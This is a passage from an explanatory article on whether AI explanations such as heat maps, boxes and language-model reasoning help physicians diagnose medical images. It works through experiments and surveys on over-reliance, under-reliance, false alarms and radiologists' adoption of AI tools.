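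A developer can use unreliable clues because she can follow them up. Grad-CAM takes one pass through the network and part of a pass back, compared with the 256 passes needed to cover every patch, so she can map thousands of X-rays and look for highlighted areas where no disease could be. If the maps often highlight the corner of the film, she can edit out the marker there and check whether the algorithm was using it. She still needs the subgroup tests even if the maps highlight nothing suspicious, because they may have missed the shortcut.

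## Do explanations make physicians more accurate?

An explanation may help a physician even if it misdescribes the model, and even a correct description is useless if she ignores it. Researchers can test whether explanations improve accuracy by giving physicians a tool's advice with and without an explanation and comparing their diagnoses. The comparison is much more informative if they count cases where the advice was right separately from cases where it was wrong.

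Suppose a physician uses a diagnostic tool to help decide whether a head scan shows a bleed. There are only two possible answers, so she is right whenever she rejects wrong advice. Without explanations, she follows the tool's advice 90% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Explanations make the advice more convincing, raising these figures to 95% and 50%. If the tool is right about 80 of 100 patients, she diagnoses 72 + 14 = 86 correctly without explanations and 76 + 10 = 86 with them, because the explanations prevent four errors but cause four others.

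| Patients the tool is right about | Correct diagnoses without explanations | Correct diagnoses with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 84 | 81.5 |
| 80 of 100 | 86 | 86 |
| 90 of 100 | 88 | 90.5 |

The explanations influence her in the same way in every row, but they help with the best tool and do harm with the worst. If explanations make physicians follow right advice more often by *g* percentage points and wrong advice more often by *h*, they raise accuracy only when the tool's own accuracy is above

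h / (g + h)

In the example this is 20 / (5 + 20), or 80%.

Supporters of explanation hope for something better, which is that explanations will help physicians tell right advice from wrong. If she followed 95% of right advice but only 20% of wrong advice, she would make 92 correct diagnoses with the 80% tool, and explanations would help however accurate the tool was. An experiment that reports only her average cannot show which effect occurred, because with a 90% accurate tool both of them raise it. (The average also counts every error equally, although missing a bleed is usually worse than ordering a needless scan.)

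### Showing where to look

An explanation might help by drawing a physician's attention to a finding she would otherwise miss. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, had 125 readers from ten countries look for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. Each reader read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with both the prediction and annotations on the scan. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, summarises the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty of the readers were radiologists, and the other 75 were trainees or physicians from other fields. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

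Readers lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following incorrect advice. Annotations made them less likely to ignore correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans with a bleed.

The proportion of right advice probably explains part of this result. If the advice is 80% accurate, a reader of 50 scans gets right advice about 40 times and wrong advice about ten times. If she ignores a fifth of the right advice, she makes eight errors. If she follows half of the wrong advice, she makes only five. Under-reliance can therefore cause more errors overall, even though each piece of wrong advice is more likely to lead to an error than each piece of right advice.

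Yesil gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis when the advice was right and came with annotations, which would raise a reader's accuracy from 80% to 88%. However, the comparison is with reading without any AI, so the figure combines the benefits of the advice and the annotations. Readers with annotated advice were also about 1.8 seconds faster per scan, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

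*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes an online experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Annotated advice helped the non-radiologists when it was correct. The radiologists already diagnosed most of the cases correctly, so they had little room to improve. The researchers analyzed only six cases and fewer physicians than they had planned, so they may have missed small effects.

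Another experiment compared two kinds of explanation for advice on chest X-rays. Researchers randomly assigned 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to see either a box around the suspicious area or a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Each physician read eight X-rays, six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice.

| Physicians' accuracy | Box around the area | Typical X-ray of the disease |
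|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance. If the figures are accurate, boxes would give better results than typical X-rays for any tool that is right more than 25% of the time. Physicians also spent less time considering advice that came with boxes and tended to accept it faster, whether it was right or wrong. They did not rate it as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed the effect. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that either format is better than no explanation.

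In this experiment, radiologists rather than a program chose the X-rays, prepared the advice and drew the boxes, so the boxes could not show how a program had reached its result. When the advice was right, physicians still did better with boxes than with typical X-rays, probably because a box shows them where to look and they can then judge the area themselves. A box is therefore more like a detailed result than an explanation of why the model gave it. Annotations on a brain scan can help in the same way.

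### When an explanation persuades

Explanations that give reasons may influence a reader more strongly than a box does. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four formats in two experiments, one with members of the public and one with physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

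In the public experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with AI, in percentage points.

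| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong. This is the pattern in the head scan example, where explanations made all advice more convincing. Compared with a prediction alone, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. By the formula above, a written explanation would raise average accuracy with any tool that is right more than about 58% of the time, if people responded to a worse tool in the same way. They might not, since people who notice a tool's mistakes often stop following its advice.

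The formats did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, so the last column makes written explanations look better than the evidence justifies. Written explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong, and that difference was narrowly statistically significant. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, attributes the overall gain to the quality of the models. She says a wrong prediction hurt performance more than a right one helped.

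A separate network classified each photograph, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for the result. When the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Xu and colleagues say that the explanations rarely mentioned signs that were clearly absent, but often relied on ambiguous, partly visible signs. An untrained reader could easily find such an explanation convincing. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have made GPT-4V sound more confident.

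In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases to diagnose, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or with one kind of advice from GPT-4: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

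| | Short answer | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases GPT-4 got right (first diagnosis) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Right advice that radiologists followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong advice that radiologists followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Only step-by-step reasoning gave a significant improvement over working alone. Radiologists who received it also scored 7.2 points higher than those who received the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

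The last row supports that conclusion only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw the short answer. They did better than the short-answer group because they followed right advice more often and because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a short answer.

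When the researchers looked only at cases where the three kinds of advice were all right or all wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the short answer and 95.8% with the list. They point out that this analysis excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, step-by-step reasoning still performed best. But all the radiologists saw the same 20 cases, so one or two cases could strongly affect any of these results.

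The short answers averaged 63 words and sometimes contained a little reasoning, so the experiment partly compares brief explanations with long ones. The experiment also differs from ordinary image reading because the written case descriptions often stated what the scans showed and gave GPT-4 plenty to reason from.

The radiologists do not seem to have examined the reasoning closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if its step-by-step reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if the reasoning was flawed. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from their own knowledge and ignored the flaws. If so, the reasoning could have prompted them to consider the diagnosis without serving as evidence for it.

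The list of five had the worst effect on over-reliance, even though physicians use such lists every day. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options seems complete, so a radiologist may stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it.

### Expertise and the difficulty of the task

In their second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. The physicians looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI, and this rose by 21.5 percentage points with it.

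Physicians gained 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 with written explanations, while the public gained more with the explanations. HospiMedica's statement that clinicians "performed best when shown only the model prediction" is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with written explanations being about 21 points worse than the bare prediction or four points better. Explanations did not noticeably help these physicians and may have done some harm.

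Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy in any format, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that physicians resist bad advice. In Zewe's article, Xu says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their own training, whereas members of the public use the explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the physicians' low unaided score makes it hard to test. A physician who gets about one diagnosis in nine right without the tool has very few correct answers that wrong advice could change. If she switches from her own wrong diagnosis to the tool's wrong diagnosis, her accuracy stays the same even though she followed the tool. To detect this, researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the tool's wrong diagnosis, as Spitzer and colleagues did.

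Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, those who were right only when the AI was right. A physician could fall into this group without ever following the AI. If she has an 11.5% chance of being right on each of two photographs with wrong advice, she will get both wrong 78% of the time. The measure is more useful for comparing groups that did the same task. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, whose share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher than the physicians' after adjustment. This modest difference is some evidence that training helps.

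In other experiments, experience did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. Dratsch's most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the advice was wrong. In the experiment with boxes and typical X-rays, physicians given wrong advice were right only about a quarter of the time, although most of them were radiologists. The contrast may arise because a primary care physician looking at a rash has a stronger independent opinion than a radiologist looking at a borderline shadow, or because the experiments measured accuracy differently.

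Expertise also affects when an explanation is useful. When the advice on chest X-rays was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with typical X-rays only if the tool's stated confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. A radiologist may need little help with an obvious finding but benefit from a mark on a doubtful one, while a less experienced physician may need both the mark and a high confidence figure. This interpretation is uncertain because the researchers also drew the boxes more precisely when the stated confidence was high.

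Explanations seem to help some specialists a little. Chanda and colleagues (2025) found that dermatologists were 2.8 points more accurate with explained advice than with unexplained advice. But an average this small may hide large differences between people. If half of a department gained eight points and the other half lost two, the average gain would be three, and the head of the department might never notice that explanations were making half of the staff less accurate. In another experiment, some clinicians did worse with explanations than without them. The explanations made participants more confident, but had no significant effect on how much they trusted or relied on the model.

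### What a review of 51 studies found

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image-reading models. The literature search ran until November 2025. For each outcome, the table includes only the studies that measured it directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
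|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions and accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness for clinical decisions | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Of the review's 51 studies, 34 measured physicians' decisions, and 23 of those (68%) reported better decisions. This is the review's main figure in favour of explanations, but it overstates their benefit because the review counts improvements over working without AI, which include the benefit of the AI's advice itself.

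In one of the studies it counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, respectively. The heat map accounted for only 0.8 points of the six-point gain, and that increase was not statistically significant. When the heat map led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

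Most of the studies are also small. The median number of participants was ten, and one study had only one clinician. Ud Din and colleagues rate 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and eight as low. These numbers add up to 52, one more than the number of studies, but the error is too small to change the conclusion that most of the evidence is weak.

The better studies found less benefit from heat maps. Besides the study of neurosurgeons, the review describes one in which 16 orthopaedists became no more accurate when they saw coloured maps along with the AI's predictions. In another, 28 clinicians looking for breast cancer did worse as the researchers added detail to the explanations. Heat maps did improve accuracy in a few small studies, and the design of the map made some difference.

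Ud Din and colleagues are more optimistic about explanations that use examples or named medical concepts. One of the few comparisons they can make within a single specialty is in prostate MRI. In one study, ten radiologists rated several heat map methods poorly, complaining that the maps marked the wrong places, and a companion study found that such methods did not help radiologists detect lesions. In a third study, seven readers scored lesions more accurately when they used an interactive explanation based on concepts. The studies also differed in design, so the type of explanation is only one possible reason for the different results.

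The case for examples is weaker than the review suggests. Its largest study of examples had 118 non-expert participants and reported advantages in understanding, trust and satisfaction. The improvement in diagnosis comes from much smaller groups, including one in which 16 clinicians went from 78.8% to 80.9%. The review also omits the experiment in which physicians did worse with typical X-rays than with boxes when the advice was right. An example may help more if it makes a physician compare two possible diagnoses than if it shows only the tool's diagnosis.

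### Whether explanations expose wrong advice

Only six of the 51 studies tested safety directly, and two of those found a benefit. This result is important despite the small number of studies, because the main argument for giving physicians explanations is that they help physicians catch errors.

In one of the six studies, ten clinicians followed the AI's predictions 86% of the time in every explanation format, although the researchers had deliberately included cases the AI got wrong. In another, explanations made six clinicians more confident whether the prediction was right or wrong. These groups are far too small to settle the matter, but larger experiments have found similar results. Ud Din and colleagues describe one with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heat maps, with or without numerical scores, did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. They excluded it from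 their totals because researchers had made the explanations by hand.

In a 2023 study, Jabbour and colleagues gave hospital clinicians advice from deliberately biased models. Heat maps did little to protect the clinicians from the bad advice, even though such explanations could show that a model relied on something irrelevant.

One reason may be that physicians do not examine explanations more carefully when the AI's advice is unsafe. In an eye-tracking study that Ud Din and colleagues cite, physicians paid no more attention to heat maps when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. The map appears in the same colours either way, so it does not show a physician which cases need a closer look.

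These experiments may also understate how often physicians face wrong advice at work. The advice readers got was usually correct in at least about three-quarters of cases, but software in practice often shows an explanation only when it flags something, so the relevant figure is the share of flags that are correct. In the screening example with 10,000 people, the tool was right about most people, but only 72 of its 568 flags were correct.

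If explanations make a physician follow five percentage points more of the true flags and 20 points more of the false ones, as in the head scan example, she finds between three and four more cancers but recalls about 99 more healthy people. Some screening programmes might accept that. But the same explanations would have raised average accuracy in an experiment where 90% of the advice was right, so a hospital that saw only that result would not expect the extra recalls.

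### Making physicians commit first

Some researchers have tried to make physicians think harder about a tool's advice by changing when they see it. In the simplest design, physicians read the image before seeing the advice, but a physician who has already recorded her own diagnosis may defend it even when the tool is right and she is wrong.

Suppose that recording a diagnosis first reduces the share of right advice she follows from 90% to 85% and the share of wrong advice from 30% to 15%. She then diagnoses 85 of 100 patients correctly, whether the tool is right about 70, 80 or 90 of them. That is one more than before with the worst tool and three fewer with the best, so recording a diagnosis first protects against a bad tool but loses some of the benefit of a good one.

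Real results are consistent with such a trade-off. In both experiments by Xu and colleagues, half the participants gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, and the other half saw the advice first. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy. However, more people counted as deferential when the AI came first, and the increase among physicians was largest with written explanations, at 19 points. The measure of deference has the weakness described earlier, but the result fits the idea that a fluent argument influences people more when they have not yet formed an opinion.

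*Calibrating Reliance* reports on simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The tasks included knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays and endoscopy. Average accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Ignoring good advice was more common than following bad advice and did more damage, as it did in Gaube's experiment. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight.

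Some direct evidence also favours showing the advice straight away. Fitton's health forum post, *Nature: Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, quotes the abstract of a paper that found clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made a judgement first. The paper also found that junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. Spitzer and colleagues cite similar research, in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. In the experiment with unexplained advice described earlier, reading the image before seeing the advice barely reduced how often radiologists adopted a wrong answer. A hospital should therefore not assume that delaying the advice is safer or more accurate just because it makes physicians think first.

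Other designs make explanations harder to accept passively. The two studies in Ud Din's review that found a safety benefit both used this approach. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, and became more accurate and better at matching their trust to the quality of the advice. In the other, the 16 clinicians who improved by two points received similar past cases to compare with the patient, with no overlay pointing to an answer. The approach seems promising because it gives physicians alternatives to weigh, but two studies with a total of 26 clinicians are not enough to justify changing how hospitals work.

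Xu and colleagues suggest that software could show detailed explanations only when the physician and the tool disagree. If her first diagnosis matched the tool's, she would see a short rationale. If it did not, she would also see similar cases or features that conflict with the diagnosis. The researchers in Zewe's article propose that the tool could respond to a physician's first diagnosis with other conditions to consider. The AI would then add possibilities instead of supporting one answer, but a list can also mislead, as it did the radiologists who over-relied on GPT-4's list of five.

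A hospital that records a first diagnosis could also test explanations on its own physicians. It could show them for a random half of the readings and, once the true diagnoses are known, count how often physicians changed wrong answers to right ones and right answers to wrong ones. If explanations increased both kinds of change, the hospital would know that they had made the tool more persuasive, and could use its record of the tool's accuracy to decide whether to keep them.

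## How physicians treat complex explanations and unexplained tools at work

In experiments, researchers show physicians an explanation and record what they decide, but in a busy department physicians can close the explanation, ignore the tool or ask the hospital to remove it. There is less research on these choices than on accuracy, and it consists mostly of small studies, surveys and a few observations of tools in daily use.

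### Adding detail

Supporters of explanation tend to expect that more of it will help physicians understand a tool better and trust it more. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested this with 28 American clinicians, 17 of them radiologists. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with a program that was about 81% accurate. At first the program showed only its diagnosis. After every ten images the researchers added more information, starting with the probability of each diagnosis, then the location of the suspected tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence within that location.

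| What the program showed | Trust | Understandable | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 3.0 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Probabilities added | 3.0 | 2.9 | 74% |
| Location added | 3.1 | 3.1 | 66% |
| Areas of high and low confidence added | 2.9 | 2.7 | 67% |

The ratings are on five-point scales. Trust did not change significantly at any step. Clinicians found the most detailed version significantly harder to understand than the simplest one and took longer to decide with it. Their accuracy was significantly lower with both versions that showed a location, but still higher than without the program.

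All 28 clinicians saw the versions in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the decline. They also saw new images with each version. If a clinician usually follows the program, one extra mistake by the program in a set of ten can lower her score by ten percentage points, which is more than the drop in the table. The added details were probabilities and locations, not reasons, so the experiment is better evidence against crowding the screen than against showing a model's reasoning.

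Using the program seems to have affected trust more than any detail on the screen did. Before the experiment, the clinicians rated their trust in AI systems in their field. Their trust in each version of the program was 0.75 to 0.94 points higher. The questions were not identical, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a second paper on these clinicians, reports that they felt more stressed when the program began to show locations, but did not find the task more mentally demanding. It also reports that when the program gave its diagnosis a probability below 90%, they trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide than when it showed no probability.

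### Poor ratings and false confidence

Ten radiologists disliked heat maps of the prostate in a study by Gulum, Trombley and colleagues (2024), *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly*. Each judged whether there was a lesion in 25 MRI images, 20 of which had an overlay from one of several explanation methods. Ud Din and colleagues describe the result as little trust, poor understanding and no clinical usefulness. In the study's own, milder summary, only some of the methods got poor ratings, and explanations improved performance by up to 20%.

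Both accounts could be right, because people can dislike something that helps them. But each radiologist saw only four images per method, so luck may explain much of the best method's lead. The researchers also hid the model's diagnosis to avoid influencing the radiologists, so they had to judge maps that explained a result they could not see. None had worked with such maps before, although they had a practice period. They said they wanted maps that were precise, consistent and not easily disturbed by image noise.

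Physicians may also believe they understand an explanation when they don't. In *Translating the machine*, Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists about AI analyses of retinal scans, which can show whether a cancer drug is damaging the eye. According to the review by Ud Din and colleagues, these clinicians often overestimated how well they understood the six kinds of output they saw. Researchers often measure understanding by asking people to rate their own, so this finding casts doubt on much of the favourable evidence about explanations.

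Wysocki and colleagues also found that explanations raised trust when the AI's output matched expert opinion. When the AI was wrong about a complex case, explanations led experienced clinicians to trust it less, while less experienced clinicians had mixed reactions.

### A decision tree that radiologists trusted but did not prefer

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of explanation. Ten British radiologists staged lung cancers, recording how far the tumour extended and whether it had reached lymph nodes or other organs. They used PET-CT, a combined scan that shows the body's structure and where tissue is taking up a radioactive sugar. For each case, the radiologist chose a stage, then saw a recommendation and then an explanation, and could revise the answer after each.

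One explanation was a heat map on the scan. Another was a plot of the features the system supposedly used to distinguish the stages. The most detailed was a decision tree that showed every step to the recommended stage. The table gives median ratings out of 5, and the first choices of the nine radiologists with usable rankings.

| | Likely to adopt | Useful | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 5.0 | 3.5 | 6 |
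| Feature plot | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Decision tree | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2 |

In interviews, radiologists said they trusted the decision tree most because its steps resembled their own reasoning, but it took more mental effort to read. Most preferred the heat map, which gave them less information but appeared on the scan they were already examining.

The radiologists said they would be more likely to adopt a system with any of the three explanations than one with none. This is limited evidence, because the ten participants are also among the paper's authors and each saw only one case per explanation. The test of usefulness compared their ratings with 1, the lowest possible score, so almost any set of answers would have passed. A consultant radiologist also prepared the recommendations and explanations from real reports, so the ratings apply to explanations better than most software could produce.

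The researchers deliberately gave each participant one wrong recommendation. Yet across about 30 cases, the radiologists changed a stage only once after seeing an explanation. They may have already recognised the wrong recommendations, in which case the explanation could only make them more confident in their own answer. When an explanation did change a radiologist's confidence, the radiologist had usually disagreed with the recommendation.

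### Why physicians set explanations aside

One reason is time. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans in a shift and spends 20 seconds on each explanation, or 33 minutes in all. If one explanation in 30 leads her to change a diagnosis, as in the staging study, she spends ten minutes on explanations for every change, and some of the changes will be mistakes. Reading an explanation only when she disagrees with the tool would take much less time, but she would never read the explanation for a wrong result she had accepted.

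Unfamiliar formats add to the effort of understanding an explanation. Most radiologists have spent years learning to read scans but have never been taught to read a feature plot. The plot was the least popular explanation in the staging study, and several participants found it too abstract. Training might help, and the clinicians in the retinal study wanted more of it. A hospital would have to weigh the cost of training against using a simpler display.

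When an explanation fits poorly with clinical reasoning, the mismatch is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the model. The feature plot showed a real flaw in the simulated system, which relied on distance from the main tumour and so oversimplified the staging rules. Participants often blamed the explanation instead and rated it as clinically irrelevant. A manufacturer that chose explanations by how much physicians liked them might drop the ones that reveal the model's mistakes.

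Baskerville and colleagues suggest letting radiologists choose how much explanation to see, with more for complicated cases. This would save time on easy cases, but a radiologist has to recognise a case as complicated before she asks for more.

### Heat maps in an emergency department

Only four of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed tested explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. In one of them, 45 emergency physicians received heat maps with chest X-rays during the first wave of COVID-19. Ud Din and colleagues report that the model was accurate but that the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

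The original paper, *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia in the emergency department* (Carlile and colleagues, 2020), is less negative. The researchers asked physicians about 202 of the X-rays. In 86% of the responses, physicians agreed that the tool was easy to use, and in 20% they said it had affected a clinical decision. These are the physicians' own reports, so they do not show whether the decisions were better. But they do not fit the claim that nobody changed anything, and the study only weakly supports the idea that physicians ignore heat maps at work.

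Two of the other studies had better results. In one, physicians at three centres graded narrowed neck arteries more accurately with an ultrasound tool that included explanations. In the other, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of fetal ultrasound scans useful in roughly three-quarters of cases. Clinicians may have liked these explanations because they referred to anatomical landmarks and image quality. A person holding an ultrasound probe can respond to a comment about image quality by taking a better picture, which a radiologist with a finished X-ray usually can't do.

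### Brain-bleed alerts

Programs that look for bleeding on head CT scans are a good test of how physicians treat tools that give little or no explanation, because they are widely used and a missed bleed can be fatal. In *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage and colleagues, 2024), radiologists at one American centre read 3,716 head scans without alerts and, a few months later, 6,238 with pop-up alerts from a commercial program. Their accuracy was 99.5% without the alerts and 99.2% with them. Reports on scans with a bleed were no faster with the alerts.

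The neuroradiologists and emergency radiologists who read these scans were already so accurate that they had almost no room to improve. The result shows that a department can introduce such a tool without any visible benefit, even if radiologists look at every alert, so it is not evidence that these radiologists ignored the alerts.

Alerts for brain bleeds can be a bigger burden where bleeds are rarer. In 2024, Del Gaizo and colleagues published an evaluation of a bleed-detection tool in a national teleradiology network, whose radiologists read scans sent from distant hospitals. The tool's sensitivity was 75.6% and its specificity 92.1%, and 2.7% of the scans showed a bleed. At those rates, 1,000 scans would produce about 20 correct alerts, 77 false alerts and seven missed bleeds. The tool was right about nearly 92% of scans, but a radiologist who noticed it mainly through its alerts would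 have found it wrong about four times in five. Scans with a false alert also took about a minute longer to read than scans the tool had correctly not flagged.

For *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian then surveyed 65 of the network's radiologists.

| Statement | Radiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
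| I trust the tool when it agrees with me | 51% |
| I trust the tool when it conflicts with my first impression | 3% |
| It finds most bleeds | 32% |
| It rarely misses an important bleed | 43% |
| False alarms are rare enough to accept | 18% |
| It has shortened my reading time | 11% |
| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess myself | 31% |
| We should keep using it | 29% |

A radiologist who trusts a tool only when it agrees with her may feel more confident, but her diagnoses stay the same. The other 97% of respondents probably do give a conflicting alert some weight, since nearly a third said false alarms make them doubt their own decisions, and some reported extra consultations with colleagues. If they gave it no weight, the tool could not help them find a bleed they had missed.

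Only a third of the physicians agreed that the tool finds most bleeds, although it had found about three-quarters of them in earlier measurements. False alarms may have lowered their opinion of the tool in general, including its ability to detect real bleeds.

The survey had no question about whether the tool should explain itself, but respondents could add comments. Twenty-two radiologists complained about false alarms, often caused by harmless calcium deposits or image artefacts, and seven said that results came late or not at all. None of the themes the researchers identified was about hidden reasoning as such, although some respondents wanted the tool to mark the suspected bleed more precisely. Del Gaizo and colleagues think that clearer marks, confidence levels or some other context might make radiologists take a conflicting alert more seriously. Such context could also help radiologists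 dismiss a false alarm faster, for example if the tool pointed to a familiar kind of calcium deposit.

### Ignoring the tool or questioning it

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines what radiologists do in the minutes after a tool contradicts them, which surveys leave out. The study is based on observations of radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, where they used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate children's bone age.

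In all three departments, the tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which made radiologists less certain. Only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer routinely used the results in their final judgements. They questioned the results by relating them to what they knew and had seen on the scan, and also reconsidered their own opinions. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this.

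This is good evidence that opacity matters at work, because Lebovitz and colleagues watched real cases and the radiologists struggled with the lack of reasons. But opacity did not prevent acceptance. The lung radiologists found a way to work with an unexplained tool, though each disagreement took extra effort. With only three departments in one hospital, nobody can separate the effect of the departments' habits from differences between the tools and the tasks. Questioning a result also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since it can lead a radiologist to accept a false finding as well as reject one.

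If a hospital buys software to save time, radiologists may have no time to question its results. Those who face many false alarms have even less reason to investigate each one, so frequent false alarms may discourage the checking that would make the tool useful.

### How many radiologists use AI

In a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, about 30% of respondents used AI in their practice. In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% did, up from 20% in 2018. Only a small fraction of members responded to the European survey, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. The 48% figure is also two years old, and many more products have come onto the market since. About 65% of the 28 clinicians in the breast ultrasound experiment had already used AI at work to help diagnose breast cancer, but they had volunteered for a study of AI.

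"Using AI" can mean anything from running one triage program to having software mark every image, and a hospital may license a tool that its radiologists ignore. So more radiologists have probably tried AI than rely on it.

The teleradiology survey is more informative about why physicians want to stop using a tool. Thirteen of the 65 radiologists wrote that the tool was of little value or that the network should get rid of it. A third of all respondents said the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits. This view was more common among neuroradiologists (52%) than other radiologists (24%), perhaps because specialists in brain scans need less help finding a bleed, though the groups were small. About a third also felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the tool. These radiologists were still using it, so the survey doesn't show who actually stopped. At a Royal College of Radiologists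 workshop, 60% of radiologists also named accuracy and reliability as major barriers to using AI, according to Baskerville and colleagues.

### What physicians say and what they do

If physicians acted on their stated doubts about AI, they would rarely accept its wrong advice. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed chest X-rays using written advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

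The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, while the other physicians rated it about the same either way. Wrong advice still made diagnoses significantly less accurate in both groups, whatever its supposed source.

This seems to contradict the teleradiology survey, in which almost nobody trusted a conflicting result, but the situations differ in two ways. Gaube's participants saw the advice along with the X-ray, so many of them had no settled opinion for it to contradict. They also knew nothing about their adviser's record, while the teleradiologists had seen many false alarms from their tool. Physicians may well follow an unfamiliar tool even if they resist one they have often seen fail.

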